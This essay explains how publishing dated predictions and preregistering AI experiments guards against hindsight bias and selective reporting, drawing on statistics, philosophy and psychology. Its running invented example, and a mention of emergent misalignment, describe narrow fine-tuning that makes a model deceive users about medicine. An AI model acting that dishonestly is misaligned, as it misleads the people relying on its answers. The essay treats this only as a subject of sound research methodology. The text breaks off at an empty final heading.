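# Publishing Expected Results Before or Alongside AI Experiments

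## What the recommendation asks researchers to do

Researchers who run experiments on AI systems usually publish their results but seldom what they expected to find. Several proposals ask teams to write down their expectations, with a date, before the main experiment, and to publish that record either immediately or with the results. The proposals borrow from medicine and psychology, where researchers increasingly register studies in advance. Supporters hope that outsiders will be able to follow the research process and that there will be less selective reporting, in which a team chooses which outcomes, conditions or studies to publish based on how they came out. They also hope to help reviewers assess hazardous findings, meaning results that show an AI system could do serious harm or that could themselves help someone cause it. A reviewer who knows what the team expected has a baseline for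 judging how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

### An invented study

Suppose a university team suspects that teaching a language model one narrow dishonest habit makes it dishonest elsewhere. The team fine-tunes a chat model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of texts, in this case customer-service conversations in which the agent hides fees from callers. The team then asks the model medical questions unrelated to fees and counts the misleading answers. In the pilot, a small trial run that shapes the design, the team used one small model and 40 questions. The model gave three misleading answers, while a copy fine-tuned on honest conversations gave none. The full experiment, whose results the team will present as the test of its idea, will use three larger models and 400 questions.

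Before starting the experiment, the team writes a page. Half of it is a plan: the models, the training data, the exact questions, the grading rule, and the comparison that will test the hypothesis (the share of misleading answers from the fee-hiding models minus the share from the honest ones, averaged over the three). The other half is a prediction. The team expects a rise of about 8 percentage points. It gives a 65% probability to a rise of 4 points or more, 20% to a rise between 1 and 4 points, and 15% to anything lower. The team adds that a rise of less than 1 point would count against its hypothesis. It then uploads the page to a public registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which time-stamps it.

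Some months later, a reviewer reads in the finished paper that scores rose by 2.5 points, and follows a link to the registry. She can check that the paper covers all three models and uses the planned grading rule. She can also see that the team had thought a rise of this size unlikely and a larger one much more probable. Without the registry entry, the team could claim to have expected 2.5 points all along, and might even believe it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known result was more predictable than it was, affects authors as well as readers.

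### Four practices that are easy to confuse

The team's page combines two practices that can be done separately, and writers on the subject often confuse both with two others.

Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of a team's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, made before the team collects its data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) defines it in nearly these terms. The team writes the plan, and nobody reviews it at the time. A reviewer may compare it with the paper later, if anyone checks it at all. Preregistration mainly guards against specification search, which means trying many models, prompts, settings or analyses until one gives the wanted result. If the invented team had tried a dozen wordings of its medical questions after the full run and reported the most alarming one, a reader could see that it differed from the registered wording.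 A registration also separates confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory work, which looks for patterns that suggest a hypothesis. If the team notices afterwards that its models mislead mainly about drug doses, it may publish that too, labelled as exploratory. The team may also change its plan. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021), written for researchers in natural language processing, accepts changes as long as the final report states them and gives the reasons.

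In a registered report, by contrast, referees review the plan and a journal provisionally accepts the paper before the results exist. Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, uses this peer review to distinguish the two practices. (The title is ironic, since he ends up unable to make the case.) The Center for Open Science, which lists more than 300 participating journals, applies the label only where review comes before anyone has observed the outcomes and a plan that passes review is accepted in principle. The invented team would submit its plan, perhaps with the pilot data, revise it in response to the referees, and only then train the three models. At a second review, the referees would check whether the team had followed the plan. Publication would no longer depend on whether the models had turned dishonest, so a null result would still be published. The referees could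 also fix a weak grading rule before the experiment ran, but the team would have to wait for the first review before starting.

A stated prediction is the result the authors expect, recorded before they see the outcome. In the example, it consists of the 8 points and the three probabilities. No referee has to approve it, because the experiment will show how good it was.

A preregistration can be valid without containing a prediction, although van Miltenburg and colleagues define the practice as specifying both what researchers will do and what they expect to find. On the AsPredicted form that they reproduce, researchers enter "the main question being asked or hypothesis being tested", so a question is enough. The invented team could enter "Does training on hidden fees raise the rate of misleading medical answers?" and complete the rest of the form without predicting anything. Even a hypothesis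 usually gives only a direction, such as "the rate will rise", which would be true whether the rate rose by half a point or by thirty. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of an AI system for generating personalised content, fixed its dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal run, and kept all failed attempts on record. Those commitments restrict what can be done with the data, but they include no estimate of how the system will score. A reviewer needs that estimate to judge how surprising the result is, and a rule that only requires preregistration might not provide it.

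Outside forecasts come from people who did not run the experiment and have not been told the outcome. The invented team might send its plan to thirty other researchers and ask each for a number. Whoever collects the estimates has to keep the result secret until all the answers are in. Forecasters can therefore give their estimates even after the experiment has finished, provided the outcome is still secret, as in the survey about emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning). Economists have built a platform for collecting such estimates, which they describe in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*.

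A team can use several of these practices at once. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* collected outside forecasts for three registered reports after referees had reviewed the plans and the *Journal of Development Economics* had accepted them in preliminary form.

### "Before" and "alongside"

"Before" here means after the pilot but before the full run. A team that has run nothing often has little to base a prediction on, and Vaccaro considers it legitimate to use pilots to refine prompts and choose models. She asks that the registration make clear where piloting ends and the confirmatory test begins. *Aegix Pulse* drew such a line by treating every previously examined case as diagnostic data only.

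A reviewer should therefore not read the prediction as a blind guess, because the invented team's 8 points come almost directly from the pilot, in which 3 of 40 answers (7.5%) were misleading. But a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to about 20%, and it provides no evidence about larger models. The prediction commits the team to an answer on these open questions. If the team had not disclosed the pilot, the same 8 points would look like foresight.

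A public entry made before the full run proves that the text existed on its date and has not been edited since, but it cannot prove that the run had not already taken place. van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a dishonest researcher could "preregister" a finished study, or register several versions and later cite the convenient one. The temptation is greater with language models than with human volunteers because repeating an experiment can cost very little, so Vaccaro's template for such studies requires authors to attest that data collection has not begun. She grants that this cannot guarantee compliance, though it does make being caught more damaging to a researcher's reputation.

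The early public entry also lets outsiders know that the study exists. According to Hilda Bastian's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* on PLOS Blogs, the psychologist Brian Nosek listed this as a benefit of preregistration at a Royal Society workshop on the practice, along with transparency of the research process. If the invented team registers and then publishes nothing, somebody can ask why. Bastian adds that registers provide this kind of accountability across a field only where nearly everyone uses them, as in clinical trials. AI research does not currently meet that condition.

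"Alongside" means that the team still writes its prediction before the full run but releases it with the results. How well the team can show that the prediction came first depends on who recorded the date. Registries let researchers keep an entry private until the work is done, and the time stamp on a private entry is as good as one on a public entry. If the team keeps a dated file on its own server, readers have to trust the team about the date. A sentence in the finished paper such as "we expected a moderate effect" has no date, so it doesn't show that the prediction came before the results.

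A prediction released alongside the results can protect a published result from hindsight, but it does little against selective reporting across studies. A team could make five private predictions and release only the one that came true, and no reader would know of the other four. A private entry does keep the team's plans secret until its release. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend private entries to researchers who fear that a rival will take their idea. The team in the invented study has a different reason for secrecy, since strangers would learn from a public entry, months in advance, which training data might make a model deceive people about medicine. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

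### Who has recommended what

No single text appears to have founded the recommendation. What exists is a set of related proposals, by people with different worries.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues wanted more reliable research on language technology. They searched the main archive of papers in their field and found four that mentioned preregistration. They drafted questions for researchers to answer about different kinds of paper. For error analyses, one question is what kinds of errors the researchers expect to find, which calls for a prediction but not for numbers. Above all, they argued for registered reports.

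The most sweeping proposal is a preregistration mandate for AI research, which Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) call "a viable avenue" in *Reproducibility*, written with policymakers in mind. They fear that papers now appear faster than anyone can sort sound findings from unsound ones. By their count, yearly publications in information and computer science rose from about 476,000 in 2019 to about 819,000 in 2024. One cause of unsound findings, they say, is postdiction, where a researcher forms a hypothesis to fit results already seen and then presents it as a prediction. Preregistration would let reviewers tell postdiction from prediction. They acknowledge that a mandate would need the agreement of venues and reviewers, and that registering a study can add stress and lengthen projects. The short passage doesn't specify which experiments a mandate would cover or whether an entry must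 state the size of the expected effect, so it is better read as a general direction than as a draft rule.

Vaccaro's proposal is narrower and more specific. It covers behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. She asks conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration, or at least have authors disclose whether they preregistered and explain why if they did not. She also suggests that funders consider making preregistration a condition of grants.

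None of these proposals is motivated by hazardous findings. Two other texts come closer. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an undated post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes that developers predict the results of model evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, before anyone runs them. In his main example, a developer submits a model and some test results to a regulator. The regulator builds further tests and describes them to the developer, but does not let the developer run them. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares these predictions with what the model does. A developer that scores near 50% probably does not understand its model, and the regulator might then ask for more tests or delay the release. Chan wants the predictions as a measure of the developer's understanding and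 does not ask anyone to publish them.

The other text, an undated forum post titled *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, sketches a registry tied to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. It counts information hazards among the drawbacks, because researchers should not be locked into publishing something dangerous and a registered study that never appears may itself tell outsiders too much. It concludes that the scheme is probably not worthwhile. The text that most directly connects preregistration to hazardous research therefore treats the hazard as a reason for caution about registering. None of these writers suggests that a reviewer could use the researchers' own prediction as a baseline for a hazardous finding. That idea combines Chan's concern with the registration proposals.

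### What AI venues require now

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams wrote in 2025 that AI venues did not require preregistration, and Vaccaro was still asking them to require it in 2026. The relevant changes venues have announced since then are options rather than requirements.

On 3 June 2026, the journal *Nature* opened registered reports to every field it covers, including engineering, and to work other than hypothesis testing, such as large-scale data collection (*Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026). It had previously accepted them only in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. An AI team should now be able to submit one. In 2021, Gundersen checked the submission guidelines of the top twenty AI journals and found that none offered the format.

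Most AI research appears at conferences, though, and Gundersen explained that registered reports fit them badly because a conference usually has one deadline and one round of review, while a registered report needs two rounds with an experiment in between. Machine learning researchers have tried advance registration on a small scale at workshops. In software engineering, ICSME's *Call for Registrations* (2026) invited researchers to submit plans for review before carrying them out. The conference organisers were working with a journal, but their agreement was not yet final when the call appeared.

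The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, now include negative results among the types of contribution that authors can select. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) also announces an official track for studies that re-examine published claims. These changes help correct the record after an experiment, but they are not a form of advance registration.

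*An Alignment Journal* announced a new journal for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A reader asked whether it would accept papers on the strength of the experimental setup, as journals do with registered reports. One of the organisers replied that the editorial board would decide, but personally thought it a low priority because the foundational work they hoped to publish seemed less exposed to publication bias than experimental psychology. A follow-up under the same title summarises the planned features, which include paid reviewers and abstracts written by reviewers but not registered reports. According to *The Alignment Journal*, the organisers planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

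## Why a prediction made in advance changes what a result shows

Supporters of advance predictions rely on two calculations. One measures how much weaker a positive result is as evidence when a team has tried many things and reported only the one that worked. The other measures how unexpected a result was. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but AI experiments often violate the assumptions behind each calculation, and people who accept both still disagree about how much registering a prediction adds.

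### The cost of an unreported search

Suppose the invented team's training on hidden fees has no effect on medical answers. If the team tests for a rise under one configuration, meaning one choice of prompt, grading rule and settings, and uses the customary 5% threshold, it will find a "significant" rise by luck 5% of the time. This is its false-positive rate. If the team instead tries 20 configurations and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them correctly show no significant rise is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 64%, and a team that reports only the configurations that worked will have a false finding to publish that often.

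A reader has a slightly different question: given that the paper reports a success, how likely is the hypothesis to be true? The answer requires two more numbers. One is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the experiment, here 10%. The other is the power, the chance that a test detects an effect that exists, here 80%. Picture 1,000 hypotheses of this kind, 100 of them true. If researchers run one planned test of each, the true hypotheses yield 80 successes and the 900 false ones yield 45. Of the 125 successes, 80 are genuine, which is 64%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the earlier 64%.)

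If researchers instead try each hypothesis 20 ways and report the best result, practically all of the 100 true hypotheses yield a success, because the chance of 20 misses in a row is 0.2^20. About 577 of the 900 false hypotheses (64%) also yield one, so only 100 of the 677 successes, or about 15%, come from true hypotheses. A reported success should therefore raise a reader's confidence in the hypothesis from 10% to 15%, but a reader who mistakes it for the result of a single planned test will raise it to 64%.

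The most important assumption in this calculation is that the 20 tries are independent. Twenty prompts tested on the same three models with the same 400 questions will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the 20 tries would count as one, and a success would again leave the hypothesis 64% likely. If the tries are partly correlated, the probability is somewhere between 15% and 64%, and readers can't tell where without knowing what the team tried. The calculation also assumes that the effect is present in every configuration or in none, and that the team publishes whenever anything works.

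Trying many configurations misleads the reader only if the paper doesn't report them all. If the hypothesis were true, about 16 of the 20 configurations should have succeeded, so reporting that exactly one did would come close to refuting the hypothesis. A complete report of the search therefore protects the reader as well as a registered plan does, provided the reader can trust that it is complete.

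Deep learning researchers do much of their searching over hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as the learning rate. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, warn that a large enough search makes false positives almost certain. Since researchers can rarely predict the best settings, Bell and Kampman suggest registering the tuning procedure or running a pilot first. They also point out that a registered analysis covers only one of many possible sets of choices. A planned test of one prompt may give a result that does not hold for another prompt, even if nobody selected the prompt for its result. To address this, they propose a multiverse analysis, which reports the results for all reasonable choices.

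### Measuring surprise

The size of the team's forecast, 8 points, matters for judging how unexpected the result was. A standard measure of surprise is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Heads on a coin believed to be fair carries one bit of surprise, and each additional bit means the outcome was half as probable. An outcome forecast at 80% carries 0.3 bits, while one forecast at 5% carries log2(20), or 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row.

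The observed rise of 2.5 points fell in the team's middle band (1 to 4 points), to which the team had given a probability of 20%. Its surprise was therefore log2(5), or 2.3 bits. If the team's probabilities were right, the average surprise over all three bands would be about 1.3 bits (0.65 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 2.3 + 0.15 × 2.7), so the result was more surprising than average but far from shocking. A reader told only that the team expected 8 points and got 2.5 might well have thought it was shocking.

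The 2.3 bits measure the team's surprise, and a forecaster with different expectations would get a different figure from the same result. A sceptical outsider who had put 60% on the middle band would get 0.7 bits, and one who had put 2% on it would get 5.6. A reviewer who uses the authors' forecast learns how wrong the authors were. She needs her own forecast, or one from people who think as she does, to learn how surprised she should be. The figure also depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. If the team had split its middle band into six equal slices, with a sixth of the 20% in each, the same result of 2.5 points would have carried 4.9 bits. Two forecasts are comparable only if they use the same bands and the forecasters fixed them beforehand. The number of bits also doesn't measure danger, since a result that everyone expected can still be alarming.

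Readers may doubt that the stated probabilities were sincere, because a team could record 5% for a result it privately thought 80% likely to make the paper look like a discovery. Statisticians discourage this with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that forecasters can expect to keep lowest by stating what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% receives a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 5% receives a penalty of (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90.

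A forecaster minimizes her expected Brier score by stating her true belief. Suppose she believes the probability is q and states r. Her expected penalty is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to (r − q)² + q(1 − q). She can change only the first term, which is zero when r equals q. If she believes the probability is 80%, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so, 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.72 for saying 5%. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she would expect 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for claiming certainty, so she would do better to exaggerate. Surprise in bits is also a proper score, but it is harsher because its penalty has no upper limit when an event happens that the forecaster gave almost no chance, while the Brier score for a single forecast never exceeds 1.

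A scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from people who care about their score. A team that gains more from a startling paper than it loses from a poor score still has a reason to distort its forecast. A single score is also weak evidence of honesty or skill, because events that a good forecaster puts at 5% still happen one time in twenty. Stronger evidence builds up over many recorded predictions.

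A numerical prediction also needs an experiment that could contradict it. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, took particle physics as their model, because physicists work out in advance what they should observe under the established theory and under its rival, and how sensitive their analysis will be. For a proposed change to a neural network, they suggested writing performance as the baseline plus μ times the expected improvement, so that μ is 1 if the change gives the full improvement and 0 if it gives none. They suspected that many published claims of record performance came from experiments that could not distinguish these two cases, because results varied too much across settings and datasets. They also found that hypotheses stated before the experiment were extremely rare in machine learning papers at the time.

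### Prediction against accommodation

Philosophers have long argued about whether a forecast made beforehand is worth more than an explanation made afterwards. They say that a theory predicts a fact if the fact is discovered after the theory is proposed, and accommodates it if the fact was already known. The encyclopedia entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Barnes, 2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when predicted than when accommodated. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Peirce and Popper among those who held a view like this.

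The bluntest argument for predicting in advance comes from the philosopher Ronald Giere, quoted in Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism*. If scientists build known facts into a hypothesis, those facts could not have refuted it, so the fit is no evidence that the hypothesis is true. But timing alone can't be what matters, because astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein had his general theory of relativity, and physicists still took it as strong support for the theory. Many philosophers therefore ask whether the scientist used the fact in building the theory. Alan Musgrave raised a puzzle about this test. If two scientists arrive at the same theory, one by fitting it to data sets P and Q and the other by fitting it to P alone, then Q supports the theory for the second scientist but not for the first, which seems odd.

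According to Choi, philosophers now widely reject the idea that prediction is better in itself. The versions that survive mostly treat a successful prediction as a sign of something else that matters. In Maher's example, someone flips a coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence. Peter calls every flip correctly in advance, while Adel watches and writes the results down. Both then say that the next flip will be heads. Their lists for all 100 flips are identical, yet most people would bet on Peter, because someone guessing would have had a one in 2^99 chance of calling the first 99 correctly. Unlike Adel's list, Peter's success is evidence of a reliable method.

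On this account, a track record matters more than any one prediction, and the record has to include the failures. Choi argues that a registry gives a fairer sample of a team's record than the published literature, which omits many negative results. This is true only if private entries eventually become public.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the coin alternates between heads and tails. Adel's forecast then looks as good as Peter's, although she had predicted nothing beforehand, because the pattern is no longer arbitrary. Choi turns this into a case of selective reporting. A paper shows 20 flips alternating perfectly, but the registered plan was for 35. The full sequence was irregular, and the researchers created the pattern by leaving out 15 flips. Someone who read only the paper would have no reason to suspect this.

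Deborah Mayo's version seems the most useful for experiments on AI. She holds that passing a test is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the test was severe, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed it if false. The procedure in the selection calculation is not a severe test, because it passes false hypotheses 64% of the time. On her view, the date on a registration matters indirectly, because it shows that nobody adjusted the test to suit the data.

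John Worrall's account helps clarify what a pilot can confirm. In the nineteenth century, John Adams used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to infer an unseen planet, keeping Newton's theory intact. Those irregularities could not by themselves support the theory, because Adams had assumed it in order to explain them. The discovery of Neptune could support it, because it was a new consequence that Adams had not used in his reasoning. Similarly, the invented team's pilot cannot confirm the figure of 8 points because it suggested that figure, but results from the three larger models can.

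Finnur Dellsén argues, by contrast, that data are more trustworthy when researchers fit a hypothesis to them afterwards. Researchers who will fit a hypothesis to whatever they find have little motive to manipulate the data, while those who have made a prediction have a reason to want it to come true. A team that has publicly predicted 8 points has that reason. Choi replies that a registered plan limits how far researchers can manipulate the data, so long as they keep to it. That is a good reply when a prediction comes with a detailed plan, but teams that publish a prediction without an analysis plan may be giving themselves a motive to manipulate the data with little to limit it.

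### The objection that good theory makes registration redundant

Szollosi, Kellen, Navarro and colleagues, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, criticize two arguments for preregistration. The strong argument is that it solves statistical problems, such as false positives accumulating over many tests. They reply that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it, so better statistics help little when the match is poor. The weak argument is that writing a plan prompts researchers to think harder about their theories, methods and analyses. Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect this to produce better theories. An early version of the paper was titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best". Donkin and Szollosi later explained in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that "redundant" meant only that preregistration is not diagnostic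 of good science. They would rather reward good arguments than any single method.

This objection could easily apply to the invented study. Perhaps the fee-hiding conversations are vaguer than the honest ones, the fine-tuned models give vaguer medical answers as a result, and the grading rule counts vague answers as misleading. The team could then register a rise of 8 points, observe exactly 8 points, and still be wrong about dishonesty. *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a real preregistered study of whether everyday exposure to inequality makes people less willing to support a redistributive policy in public. The result went in the opposite direction but was consistent with noise, and the researchers at once proposed an opposite theory to explain it. The post also discusses whether success would validate predictions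 made by flipping coins. It would do so only slightly, because a coin picks the right direction half the time, so a correct call provides only one bit of information.

Still, the registration made the change of theory visible. In *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, Wagenmakers agrees with nearly all of the critics' main arguments but rejects their title. He grants that in a perfect world, strong theory would constrain the analysis sufficiently, or ideal reasoners would update on fully reported data, but he notes that in the actual world even astrophysicists need a firewall between the analyst and the data. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends registration as harm reduction, a term from public health for limiting the damage of a practice without ending it. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek and colleagues stress flexibility that researchers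 do not notice in themselves and that good arguments alone would not reveal.

If theory makes a hypothesis 90% likely before the experiment, the earlier arithmetic makes it 99% likely after a planned success and 93% likely after the best of 20 unreported tries. With a 10% prior, the same two figures were 64% and 15%. Preregistration is therefore nearly redundant where theory is strong, as the critics say, and matters most where theory is weak. In AI research, theory is mostly weak. Bell and Kampman observe that theoretical findings about simple networks rarely carry over to the complex models in use, which researchers understand mainly by experiment. Preregistration cannot supply the missing theory, however. Lakens (2025), who supports the practice, says that it makes a study neither better nor worse if the researchers are perfectly honest; its value lies in letting other people check.

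### Which surprising results to publish

Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, work out when journals should give priority to surprising results, meaning those that depart far from expectations. In their model, a journal and the public start with the same prior about some quantity that matters for policy. The journal receives a study with an estimate and a standard error. If the journal publishes the study, the public updates its belief and acts on the new belief. If not, the public takes the action it would have taken without the study. Publication also has a downside, such as drawing attention away from other studies. Publishing a result that leaves the public's action unchanged therefore has this downside and no benefit.

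For a policy that can vary continuously, with a loss equal to the squared error, the best rule is to publish when the estimate differs from the prior mean by at least (1 + S²/σ²)√c. Here S is the study's standard error, σ is the standard deviation of the prior, and c is the penalty for publishing, in units of loss. Suppose readers of the invented study expect a rise of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is 2, and c is 9, the loss from a 3-point error. The cutoff is then 1.25 × 3, or 3.75 points. The journal should publish the finding of 2.5 points, because it is 5.5 points below expectations and would lower readers' estimate from 8 to 3.6. It should not publish a finding of 6 points, which is only 2 points below expectations.

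An editor who looked for statistical significance would publish the 6-point result and reject the 2.5-point one, because 6 points are 3 standard errors from zero and 2.5 points are 1.25, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Frankel and Kasy compare the estimate with what people believed, not with zero, and set their cutoff by costs and benefits instead of convention. If readers had expected no rise, 2.5 points would fall below that cutoff and the journal should not publish the result. The rule therefore requires a record of what readers believed beforehand. A forecast from the intended audience would come closer to those beliefs than the authors' prediction does.

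The rule makes published results less statistically credible. If a journal publishes only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect is zero, every published 95% confidence interval misses the true value. Frankel and Kasy prove that published estimates are unbiased for every possible true value only if the decision to publish doesn't depend on the estimate. Leaving results unpublished also misleads people, because those who see no paper keep their old beliefs without considering that a study may have found something unremarkable. The best rule that keeps ordinary inference valid is to select studies by their precision. In the example, that means publishing every study with a standard error below about 3.5 points, whatever it found. Registered reports similarly accept a study based on its design.

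Unsurprising results gain some value when the model includes later evidence. A precise study that doesn't change the average belief can keep the public from overreacting to a later noisy study. This benefit shrinks if the later evidence is good enough to correct beliefs anyway, or too poor to change anyone's mind.

Replicability, relevance to decisions and plausibility are separate goals of publication, and they favour different findings (Kasy, 2021). In their online appendix, Frankel and Kasy (2020) show that a journal should reverse the rule and prefer results near the prior mean if it wants its published estimates to be as close as possible to the truth. They also consider studies whose true precision nobody can observe. An extreme estimate from such a study is evidence of a coding error or a bad design, so it may justify a smaller change in beliefs than a moderately surprising one. In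 an AI experiment, a faulty grading script could produce such an estimate.

The basic model also takes the supply of studies as given, whereas Jagadeesan and Viviano emphasise that what journals publish affects which research gets done. Publication rules would likewise affect which predictions researchers make. Authors cannot change the prior in Frankel and Kasy's model, because it belongs to the journal and the public. But if journals measured surprise against a team's own forecasts, the team could improve its chances of publication by forecasting badly on purpose. Real evaluators may not reward surprise anyway. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) presented economists with hypothetical studies in *The Null Result Penalty*, and the economists thought a null result even harder to publish if experts had predicted a large effect.

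## Experiments on how readers and reviewers judge results

An editor applying Frankel and Kasy's publication rule without a record of readers' earlier beliefs could ask readers, after they see the result, what they would have expected. Psychologists have found that people answer inaccurately because they can't set aside what they now know.

### Remembering what one expected

The classic experiments on hindsight bias appear in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurka victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups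 also read a final sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

Students who read no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. False reports also raised estimates. Students who read no outcome put the chance of a Gurka victory at 21%, and those who believed a false report of one put it at 38%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with about 370 students and four events, which gave him 24 such comparisons. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated chance in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its odds. It also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who read of a British victory rated the importance of British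 officers having learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who read of a Gurka victory.

Part of this shift could be reasonable, since an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If two of the first four draws are blue, the chance of blue on the fifth is 50%. If the fifth is blue, the estimated chance of blue should rise, to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. Someone who gives a British victory a higher probability after learning of it might only be updating in the same way.

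Two further experiments make this defence hard to maintain. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done had they not known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really had not known it. He asked a different class, of 94 students, to guess how uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than classmates who did not. Neither question asked for an updated estimate, so knowing the outcome gave students no good reason to answer higher.

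The most relevant study for a research team may be Fischhoff and Beyth's, which tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the researchers asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The invented team could similarly misremember its forecast of 8 points as a more modest one.

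The larger hindsight bias is, the more a written prediction can correct. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which is equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. They also found that almanac-style general-knowledge questions can produce an unusually large effect, so experiments that use them may exaggerate the bias. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a close replication of Fischhoff's experiment on ignoring the outcome. With 890 people, they found a larger difference of 0.60 standard deviations. However, FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also lists two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, but on these figures a reader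 without a recorded forecast will usually be somewhat, but seldom wildly, wrong about what she would have expected.

### Findings that seem obvious afterwards

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) ran three experiments on how predictable scientific findings seem once people know them. All participants read how a study had been designed. A hindsight group also read the result, while a foresight group considered the same result as a hypothetical one. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hindsight group found the result less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the study. Chen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the groups, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

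Slovic and Fischhoff also found that the bias shrank, but did not disappear, when they had people in the hindsight group explain how the study could have come out the other way.

Munnich and colleagues hoped to learn more about why this works, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. They gave participants material from four published studies, on subjects such as television and language delay in children. One group explained why the result might occur, without knowing that it had. A second group read the result and explained it, and a third read both the result and a plausible explanation. Everyone then explained how the opposite result could have occurred, and rated how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to replicate.

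The expected bias barely appeared. Among 112 online workers, those who did not know the results were the most surprised on average in all four cases, but the groups differed reliably in only one. Among 166 psychology students, surprise did not differ reliably in any case, and students who had read an explanation were, if anything, more surprised than those who did not know the results. Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining the opposite result removed the bias from everyone. That would be useful because a journal could easily ask every reviewer to do the same, but the experiments could not test this because every group did the exercise. The groups were also small, with about 37 people each in the first experiment and 55 in the second. At that size, a comparison of two groups on a single study would miss a difference of 0.40 standard deviations roughly half the time.

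A journal that tried the exercise would need to keep it short. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and colleagues in which people who gave two thoughts about a different ending to the Gurka war came to think that ending more likely, while people who had to give ten came to think it less likely. Presumably the second group struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the ending was far-fetched. A reviewer who has to list ten ways an AI experiment could have failed might likewise become more convinced that it was bound to succeed.

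Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Wong gave people descriptions of 12 studies of teaching methods, each with either its real result or the opposite one. Adding an explanation made the stated result seem more obvious. Research papers nearly always explain their results, so reviewers are usually in the same position as the readers who were given an explanation.

Preserving a reviewer's surprise could have a drawback, though. In the experiment with online workers, people who found a result more surprising also thought it less likely to replicate, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.47 across the four studies. The students showed the same pattern for three of the four. That reaction is often sensible, but if a prediction reminds reviewers how unexpected a finding was, they may doubt the finding as well as take more notice of it.

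These psychologists tried to reduce hindsight bias by having people imagine other results. A dated prediction is a different remedy, and the argument for it is indirect. Readers who can look up an expectation do not have to reconstruct one, though they still have to take it into account when they judge the paper.

### The same manuscript with different results

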